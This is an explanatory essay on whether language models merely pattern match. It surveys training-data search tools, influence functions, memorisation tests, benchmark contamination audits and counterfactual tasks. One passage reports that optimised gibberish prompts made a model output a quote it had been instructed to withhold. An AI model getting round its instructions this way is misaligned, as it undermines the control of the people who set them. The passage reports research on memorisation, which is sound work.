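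Even if one of these versions is true of a model, the model may be doing more than matching patterns. o1-preview's accuracy depended on frequency, but it still decoded 47% of the least likely messages correctly. An unlikely sentence is almost impossible to guess, so the model must have been applying the cipher to some extent.

The word "only" is harder to judge when the explanation is a bundle of rules. Nikankin and colleagues place their bag of heuristics between memorisation and a general procedure. Some of its rules are sound arithmetic, such as the rule that the difference of two even numbers is even. Long multiplication is also a collection of memorised facts with a method for combining them, but unlike the bag, it works for numbers of any length. Somebody who calls the bag "only pattern matching" should therefore expect it to fail on some arithmetic problems where the school method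 succeeds, and should be able to say which ones.

Others reject the word "only" because of how developers now train models. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, a 2025 blog post, argues that reinforcement learning makes models pursue goals and discover sequences of actions that were not in their original training data. Its example is Grok 4, which used half of its training compute for reinforcement learning. This argument is a good reason to test newer models again, but it can't replace the tests. OpenAI also trained o1 by reinforcement learning, and o1's accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was.

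To justify the "only" in "only pattern matching", a defender needs to find a task that the model could solve in some other way, and then show that the model does no better than guessing when matching doesn't help. Chang and colleagues' models did no better than guessing on items outside the coverage, but no other method could have solved those items either.

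## How to check what was in the training data

The claim that "something like it was in the training data" is hard to check because it doesn't specify which text. For a few models, anyone with an internet connection can check a more specific claim, such as that the corpus contains Marta's violin story word for word. Showing that the model's answer depended on the story is much harder.

### Searching for exact words

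A corpus of a trillion tokens is too long to read through for every query. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, got around this by sorting the corpus beforehand. Their search engine uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of whatever follows from there. Here is a corpus of nine words:

> the dog saw the cat and the dog ran

Its suffix array looks like this:

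| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the dog ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat and the dog ran |
| 3 | 8 | dog ran |
| 4 | 2 | dog saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 7 | 4 | the cat and the dog ran |
| 8 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 9 | 1 | the dog saw the cat and the dog ran |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. "The dog" takes up places 8 and 9, so it occurs twice. To find the first of these places, the engine checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats. Even with 1.4 trillion entries, this takes only about 41 steps.

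The real engine sorts tokens instead of words. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it counts a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens and put a search page for them on the web. The engine can also find documents that contain several phrases at once or any of several alternatives. A search for "violin", "look first" and either "cupboard" or "attic" would find reworded retellings of Marta's story, but not the version with Tomas and his yeast.

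Liu and colleagues also turned the engine into a program that predicts text by literal matching. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the text so far that also occurs in the corpus, and predicts whatever followed it there. They tested it on human-written documents, with 360 billion tokens to match against. It gave the correct next token a probability of more than one half 47% of the time, and more than 75% of the time where at least 15 tokens of context had a match. It was good at finishing common phrases and names but poor at recalling facts. Researchers can test the claim that a language model does no more than this by giving the model and the matching program the same false-belief stories and comparing their answers.

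Before the test, Liu and colleagues removed from the corpus any documents that overlapped too much with the test documents. They note that it isn't obvious what to remove, since a sentence that appears in both might be contamination or just a common quotation.

### Matching an answer to its sources

With a search engine, a researcher has to guess which phrases to look for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that starts from the model's answer. It works for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of their training data. For one of these models, the data come to 3.2 billion documents, including the examples used after pretraining. The tool goes through five steps:

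1. It finds the stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and aren't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run on past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each of these stretches.
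4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer. When an OLMo model solved a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten. OLMoTrace found this calculation word for word in the data used after pretraining, which may be where the model learned it. But even a student who had copied the line from a textbook would have had to realise that the problem called for it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

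The tool also misses sources that differ slightly from the text being checked. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, so a long piece of code breaks into short fragments that many documents share. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces of more than 15 it was much worse than another method at ranking the true source first. Changing a name in a story, such as Marta to Tomas, interrupts matches in the same way.

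### Estimating which documents mattered

The direct way to test whether an answer depended on a document is to delete the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions instead use the trained model to estimate how the answer would change.

They rely on gradients. The gradient of the penalty on a text lists, for each parameter, how fast the penalty would rise if that parameter increased a little. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. So if a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document will also have made the answer more likely. The estimate is:

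influence of document on answer = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the gradient, and H corrects for the fact that changing some parameters affects the penalty much more than changing others. If we ignore H, we just multiply the matching entries and add them up. Take an invented model with two parameters and an answer whose gradient is (2, −1):

| Document | Gradient | Influence on the answer |
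|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3 |

Document A made the answer more likely, B made no difference and C made it less likely. In a real model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved doing short calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slopes of lines or solving simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answer.

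If the models had looked up their answers, documents containing those answers should have ranked near the top. For factual questions they often did:

| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 short sums, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained a step of the answer but ranked below the top 500, so the answers to the reasoning questions weren't simply missing from the sample.

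The documents that most influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show a method. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the others too, whereas most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents. Explanations of how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code, were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Some of the overlap between slope questions came from the layout of the answers, but the overlap mostly disappeared for similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning.

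This is evidence that these models had not stored the answers to the sums. They could still be pattern matching in the sense that they calculate slopes using a method learned from documents that calculate other slopes. But anyone who defends that version is close to saying that the models can calculate slopes.

The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the training data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been rare ones that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left out the data used to fine-tune the models.

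Influence scores are estimates, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked them by retraining in *Under the Influence*. They removed the sentences that expressed certain facts or contained certain grammatical constructions, and trained a second model on what was left. For the cases that only the first model got right, they looked at which sentences had the highest influence scores. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the removed construction. For facts, the highest figure was 35%. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one half of it, such as Paris without France. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", a keyword search found the right construction every time, while the influence methods reached at most 30%.

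The retraining also showed that a model doesn't necessarily depend on a relevant document just because its training data contains one. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts for which it had enough evidence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of those facts, the new model failed on only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the questions were multiple choice, so the new model could have reached some answers by elimination. Even so, for some 400 facts, a search of the original corpus would have found a sentence linking the two halves that the model apparently didn't need.

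### What counts as memorised

Saying that a model memorised a text is a stronger claim than saying the text was in its training corpus, and researchers don't agree on how to define memorisation. Most studies give a model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024).

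Requiring an exact match can miss memorised text. The survey cites work by Ippolito and colleagues, who found that the measured amount of memorisation can double if near matches count. Exact matching can also count text that the model wasn't trained on, because some text is easy to continue. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) filtered passages out of the training data and found that models could still complete some of them exactly, including a list of American presidents with their dates and a run of weekdays in December. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that many of the passages a small OLMo model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

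Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a different test. They count a text as memorised if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation. To look for the shortest prompt, a program starts with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the model more likely to produce the text. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it adds five. The prompts it finds are usually gibberish.

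The idea is that if a short prompt is enough to produce a longer text, the rest of the text must be stored in the model. The test can also detect stored text that a model doesn't output when asked. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a model not to give famous quotes, it refused, but a prompt with a few optimised tokens still produced one. They accept that the test is less reliable for prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long text that the model doesn't need to have memorised.

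Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found a more serious problem. They found a 14-token prompt that made the model Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, a line-to-prompt ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026. That ratio is 1.05, so the model counts as having memorised a remark made long after it was trained.

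The comparison is imperfect because Cooper and colleagues loosened the criterion for success, and because the Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark itself, which a stricter version of the test could penalise. Schwarzschild and colleagues had also found that texts written after a model's training generally have low ratios, but without such texts nobody could tell how high a ratio has to be.

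Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that every claim of memorisation needs a matched comparison. A researcher collects passages that the model can't have seen but that are otherwise like the suspected one, with the same source, format and length. The researcher then measures how probable the model makes each passage, given the text before it, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (number of unseen passages + 1)

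If four of 999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspected one, p is 5/1000, or 0.5%. That is low enough to call the passage memorised if the researcher decided beforehand to accept a false alarm rate of 1%.

They applied the idea to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the cutoff. Given 50 tokens of context, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was only predictable text. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

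Dividing one rate by the other gives the strength of the evidence. An exact match of 10 tokens multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by about 4, and a match of 50 tokens multiplies them by about 18. The figure for 50 tokens is probably too low, because the one newer passage that matched contained text from the training data.

Finding a book in the training corpus doesn't show that the model can reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues compared books that Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. For each pair, they removed quotations of older works from the later book, then counted a passage in the earlier book as memorised if it scored higher than anything left in the later one. By this measure, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training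 data. This isn't surprising, because a model can store only a little of its corpus.

Some texts can't be matched with newer ones by the same author. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and Arthur Conan Doyle will write no more of them. A researcher could compare them with recent detective stories by other authors. However, a model trained on most of the Holmes stories would predict one left out of its training data more easily than a story by another author, so a high score might come from familiarity with Conan Doyle's style. Cooper and colleagues would allow the comparison as long as the researcher states which texts were compared.

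False-belief stories don't have this problem, because an experimenter can write new ones in the same style. If the textbook version of Marta's story is far more predictable to the model than twenty new stories, the model has probably memorised it. This doesn't show how the model answers the question at the end, because even a psychologist who knows the story by heart could work out the answer instead of recalling it.

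### A suspicion that proved right

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests it can't see. The original human-written solutions are public, so they could easily end up in a training corpus.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this had happened. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

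OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and had 15 turns to get each model to reveal details. A second model judged how much each answer revealed, and another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the details itself. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions.

Some of OpenAI's examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after a hint that the program shouldn't query its database when the username is missing, but a good programmer could have guessed most of that fix from the hint. The outputs from two other models are much harder to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the old and new versions of a line of code from little more than the task's identification number.

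By Cooper and colleagues' standard, OpenAI should also have questioned the models about similar tasks the models couldn't have seen. Its closest test used a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

The audit is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. But it doesn't say how many points this added to their scores, so the audit doesn't show that the models solved the benchmark from memory.

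The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 didn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. A model that uses that name anyway has either guessed it by luck or seen the solution, so unfair tests can help expose contamination.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

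### When a search finds nothing

A failed search counts against a claim about the corpus only as far as it would have succeeded if the claim were true. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 60% chance that the corpus contains a close copy of Marta's story, and that a search would find such a copy 80% of the time. If the search fails, Bayes' rule gives:

P(copy | nothing found) = 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.23

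If a search for the exact wording would find only 10% of close copies, finding none lowers the probability that the corpus contains one only from 60% to 57%. A researcher can estimate the search's success rate by collecting retellings known to be in the corpus and counting how many the search finds.

When searches for matching words have a low success rate, the usual reason is that they miss paraphrases and translations. Ruis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that rephrased test questions in the training data can affect a model's score even though these searches miss them. In the rankings by Ruis and colleagues, the answers to English factual questions often turned up in Spanish or Portuguese documents. Someone who searches for Marta's story only in English may miss a version that helped the model.

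Outsiders can't search the training corpus of most commercial models. They can search the public web instead, as mathematicians search the literature for an earlier version of a model's proof. If the story was online before the model's cutoff, it may well have been in the corpus. Even if it wasn't online, the company could have paid people to write something similar. Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, which may never appear online and can include reworded versions of well-known tests. A matched comparison avoids some of these difficulties because it requires only the cutoff date and the probabilities the model gives to each passage. However, many companies don't reveal those either.

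A model's failure to reproduce a text is even weaker evidence of whether the text was in the corpus. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model failed to reproduce the next 50 tokens of more than 99% of the passages it had been trained on. Such a failure therefore lowers the odds that a passage was in the corpus by less than 1%. This is slight evidence that the passage was absent, though Cooper and colleagues say it is no evidence.

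A defender of the pattern-matching explanation who searches the corpus and finds no match can reasonably suggest that it contains a paraphrase, but should then say how close the paraphrase has to be. Researchers can search for "a story in any language in which someone moves an object without its owner's knowledge", but searching for "text from which one could learn that people act on what they have seen" would not test the explanation, because every large corpus contains such text.

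## How to build tasks the training data does not contain

An experimenter who can't search a training corpus can instead write a test that the corpus is unlikely to contain. Any test she writes will still resemble something in the corpus in some way. Controlled novelty means building test items that differ from the training data in a known respect and to a known degree, so that everyone can say beforehand which explanations a high score would rule out.

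### Choosing what is new

The experimenter can change the items, the words, the rules or the whole kind of task. Here is what each change could look like for the story in which Marta leaves her violin in the cupboard and her brother moves it to the attic:

| What is new | Example | What a high score counts against | What a defender can still suppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | A baker leaves a jar of yeast on a shelf | Recall of this particular story | The corpus contains the plot |
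| Words | "Marta glims her drosk in the velp" | Associations between familiar nouns and verbs | Word order and endings reveal the plot |
| Rules | In Marta's village, people search everywhere else before the place where they left a thing | Repeating the usual answer | The corpus contains similar reversals |
| Kind of task | A game without instructions, in which the player must discover that other characters act on what they have seen | Matching that needs the story format | The model has practised on similar games |

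Whether a story counts as new depends on how we measure distance. The baker's story is far from Marta's if we count the nouns that differ, but the distance is zero if we count the events that differ. The defender and the experimenter should agree on a measure before the test, so that nobody can choose one to fit the scores.

Writing items at several distances from the training data also helps. If the model matches patterns and the distance measure is right, accuracy should fall as distance grows. That prediction is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a single low score.

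### Keeping the difficulty equal

New items can be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. One precaution is to give people both versions and subtract whatever they lose from what the model loses:

novelty effect = (model's score on familiar items − model's score on new items) − (people's score on familiar items − people's score on new items)

This works only to the extent that the same things are hard for people and for models, so a second precaution is to match the items themselves. If a new story has three characters and twenty sentences, the experimenter should compare it with a familiar story with the same number of each.

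When the experimenter changes a rule, she also needs to check whether the model understood the change. She can ask an easy question whose answer differs under the old and new rules, such as whether someone in Marta's village who left her keys on the table would look for them there first. A model that gets this wrong may have failed the main task only because it didn't understand the instructions.

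### Fresh copies of an old test

GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and researchers suspected that some models had been trained on the problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of new problems in the same style. In one problem, someone buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a total profit of $24, and the solver must find the selling price per share.

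People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. They looked at three existing problems and wrote new ones that needed about the same number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 remained after other people solved them independently and got the same answer, and 1,375 of those passed a further quality check. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

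They checked the match in several ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 1,205 attempts, guessers would do at least that well about 6% of the time.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new ones were probably no harder.
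- Two models whose training data are older than GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. Both were weak at arithmetic, though, so this check could have revealed only a large difference.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Chance would explain a much smaller drop, since the score of a model that solves 80% of such problems typically varies by only about 1.2 points between sets of 1,205 problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower, solved over half of the new problems.

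Memorisation probably explains part of the gap. Models that gave the old problems a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But the Llemma models lost little, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8k problems. One Mistral-based model lost a lot, even though it gave the old problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the correct chains of reasoning from another model that developers had used to grade its steps.

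The leading models' results are evidence against the claim that they had merely memorised GSM8k, but not against the claim that they had learned templates for such problems. The new set copies the old one so closely that people can barely tell them apart, which makes the comparison fair but also means that the new problems follow the same templates.

New items can also end up in later training data. Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies whose models they tested, so they kept a few back in case the rest leaked. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025. Anyone repeating the test on a model trained since then should write a new set.

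### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well, such as adding numbers, judging chess moves and running computer programs, and changed an assumption in each that people usually leave unstated. For addition, they changed the assumption that numbers are in base 10.

Base 9 has no digit 9, and the second digit from the right counts nines. To add 27 and 34, we start with 7 + 4, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 62, whereas in base 10 it is 61. A sum like 23 + 34 is useless for this test because the answer is 57 in both bases, so a model that ignored the new rule would still get it right.

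As a comprehension check, Wu and colleagues asked for the next number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 28 comes just before 30. GPT-4's results, in percent, were:

| Base | Next number | Adding two-digit numbers | Adding step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
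| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly, but it added correctly in base 9 less than a quarter of the time. This is strong evidence that its perfect score in base 10 depended on familiarity with base 10. Giving it 16 examples raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4% without changing its parameters, so the low initial score isn't evidence that it couldn't learn to add in base 9.

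The drop was more damaging in chess, where GPT-4 had to judge whether the first four moves of a game were legal. Guessing would have scored 50%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it scored 87.8% with the usual starting position and 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped places. It answered every comprehension question about the new positions correctly.

The measure of distance also matters. GPT-4 was worse at addition in base 9 than in base 8 or 16, even though base 9 is closer to base 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to bases 8 and 16 being more common, so frequency was the better measure for addition. For guitar chords, accuracy mostly fell as the strings moved further from their normal tuning, although GPT-4 did best on the altered tuning that guitarists use most. To predict results on a new task, a researcher has to say which measure applies before running the test.

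Wu and colleagues did not test people, and they accept that the changed tasks may be harder. Adding in base 11 uses an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. These differences seem too small to explain a fall from 100% to 23.4%, but they make the smaller gaps hard to interpret. They also note that they can't know how rare their changed rules are in the training data. If some are fairly common, the gap for truly unfamiliar rules could be larger.

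GPT-4's percentages are dated, and two-digit sums may be too easy for newer models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) addresses this by varying the length of the problems. It gives models from the DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, with ten lengths, 50 problems of each length and 32 attempts at each problem. An experimenter can look for a length at which a model gets some decimal problems wrong, then compare its accuracy in the two bases at that length.

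### What a drop in score means

Researchers often conclude more from a drop in accuracy than it supports. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, trained by reinforcement learning, on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. The paper concludes that models given such premises "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge".

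Suppose that a model recites on a share r of the problems. Reciting always gives the right answer to the familiar version and the wrong answer to the changed one. On the remaining problems, the model works out the answer and succeeds at a rate s with either version. For the larger model:

familiar version: r + (1 − r) × s = 0.748

changed version: (1 − r) × s = 0.412

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r = 0.336, so s is 0.412 / 0.664, or about 0.62. On these assumptions, the model recited on about a third of the problems and solved 62% of the others. If the changed problems were also harder, it recited on even fewer. Lucky guesses might account for some of its correct answers, but the drop shows only that the model relied partly on what it had memorised.

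Wu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results. They found that models which did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones too, and they describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum.

### The dispute over letter puzzles

The dispute over letter puzzles discussed earlier shows how changing a task's rules can be used in an argument. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", so "i j k l" should become "i j k m".

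Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. They had written the puzzles themselves, along with a new kind called digit matrices. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types, and the researchers concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the digit-matrix results with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download.

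Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that the items might be new but the type of puzzle was not, since several websites discuss letter puzzles. They shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order, which began "x y l k w b", in every prompt. They also made the steps two letters long, so that "x y l k" became "x y l b". GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the answers right on four of the six types. It did about as well as before on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require finding a new letter.

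Before Hodel and West tested people, Taylor Webb had seen GPT-3's results and expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too. This testable prediction was wrong, because the scores of 121 students stayed high.

However, Hodel and West's comprehension check was weak. It required GPT-3 to keep only 30% of its original accuracy after a smaller change, and GPT-3 fell short on one type. They also demanded that anyone who claims a model reasons about new problems at least show that its training data contain neither the problems nor variations of them, which they themselves considered nearly impossible.

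Lewis and Mitchell's *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* reported a similar drop with shuffled alphabets. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to both critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They blamed the drop on counting, which the task requires because the solver has to find each letter's position in the shuffled list.

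To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could count by writing and running code. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps, not significantly different from people's results. GPT-4 without code did clearly worse than people. Of the 50 wrong answers from the version with code, 23 followed a different but valid rule. For instance, the change from "x k l y w" to "x y l k w" could come from sorting the letters or from swapping the second and fourth.

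Webb and colleagues also addressed the possibility that GPT-4 had seen Hodel and West's puzzles, which were online before its training cutoff. They created a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well with it as it had on Hodel and West's puzzles. They also tested an older version of GPT-4, trained before the puzzles appeared, and it did about as badly without code as the newer version did.

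But the version with code could also reason at length before answering, while the prompt for GPT-4 without code asked for only the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from working in steps. The results on one type of puzzle with two-letter steps do support the counting explanation. The version with code got nine out of ten wrong because it hadn't used its code to measure the size of the step. On the tenth, it measured the step with code and got the answer right.

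A simpler test would be to number the letters in the prompt, as in "x1 y2 l3 k4", and ask a model without code for the answer alone. If counting is the problem, its score should rise about as much as it did with code.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then published a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which varied how much the alphabet was changed. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with other symbols. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the changed ones, especially the symbols. On the hardest puzzles all scores were low, with 26.0% for people and 19.5% for GPT-4, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of novelty.

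The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. Puzzles with one-letter steps require little more than this, so difficulty with counting is a less convincing explanation for failures on them.

The study's results for digit matrices are harder still to blame on counting letters. These are grids of numbers in which the solver must work out the pattern and fill the empty cell. In the original version the empty cell is always the last one. Lewis and Mitchell either replaced the digits with symbols or moved the empty cell:

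| Version | People | GPT-4 | Novelty effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% | |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% | 0.7 points |
| Empty cell moved | 77.1% | 47.7% | 38.9 points |

The novelty effect in the last row is (81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1). The symbols hardly affected performance, even though they changed how every cell looked. Moving the empty cell had a large effect, although GPT-4 had found it in all nine trials on a simple grid. One possible reason is that when the empty cell comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what pretraining teaches a model to predict.

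Lewis and Mitchell tested only models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, without step-by-step reasoning, and left models trained to reason for later work. *Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) instead examines models' internals and describes parts that turn tokens into abstract variables, parts that continue the sequence of variables, and parts that turn the result back into a token. If models solve letter puzzles this way, they are doing more than comparing strings.

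*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) looked for this mechanism in two small open models as they solved letter puzzles. After two examples, both could usually replace a letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing a letter with the previous one was harder, and a Gemma model chose the right letter only 23.6% of the time. People nearly always recite the alphabet forwards, so this may be a frequency effect. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, so they don't show whether the mechanism works with a shuffled one.

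### Invented words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with nonsense, but kept small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed". They then asked models to translate the result into normal English. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

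No model can have learned what a zawk is from its training data, but the passage contains clues. In it, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down". If this means she pulled up a zawk and sat down, a zawk is probably a chair.

To make sure the models weren't recalling the originals, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas used some texts posted online the same day. One was a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch kind of bacon is safe to eat raw. The model turned it into a question about whether the seasoning MSG is safe to eat in the United States. With a hint, it moved the story to the Netherlands and made the food smoked beef. In both versions, the writer buys the food with a partner, they each taste some, and then the writer reads the label.

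Many worried posts about food have a similar plot, so it is hard to know how much of this the model recovered from the nonsense. Researchers could test this by asking the model to invent such posts without seeing the nonsense version, then measuring whether its translations are closer to the original than the invented posts are.

In the most extreme example, the researchers replaced every content word in a passage about American law with "BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified that the passage was about federal law overriding state law, and that a federal court had stopped Massachusetts from enforcing a labelling law. But it said the law covered warnings on cigarette packets, while the original passage was about hearing aids. In 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts's tobacco advertising rules because federal law overrode them, so the model may have filled the gaps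 with a case in its training data.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas credit these results to pattern matching, which they consider a key ingredient of intelligence rather than an alternative to it. The patterns they have in mind range from single words and idioms to sentence templates, such as a subject followed by a verb and two objects. They think that people process language in the same way, and that the results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model is a parrot or a database.

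Their definition of pattern matching is broad, but it still excludes procedures that ignore content. A calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, because its method doesn't depend on which numbers it receives. If a model matches patterns in this sense, its accuracy should depend on what a problem is about, even when the subject doesn't affect the answer.

A logic problem can test this, but the nonsense passages can't, because even a perfect reasoner would have to guess their most likely meaning. From "every zawk is a drosk" and "this is not a drosk", it follows that this is not a zawk, whatever the words mean. Equal accuracy on believable, absurd and nonsensical versions of such arguments would count against pattern matching. But Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, reasoning step by step, solved 98.8% of a set of logic problems and only 82.7% after they rewrote the premises to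 contradict common sense.

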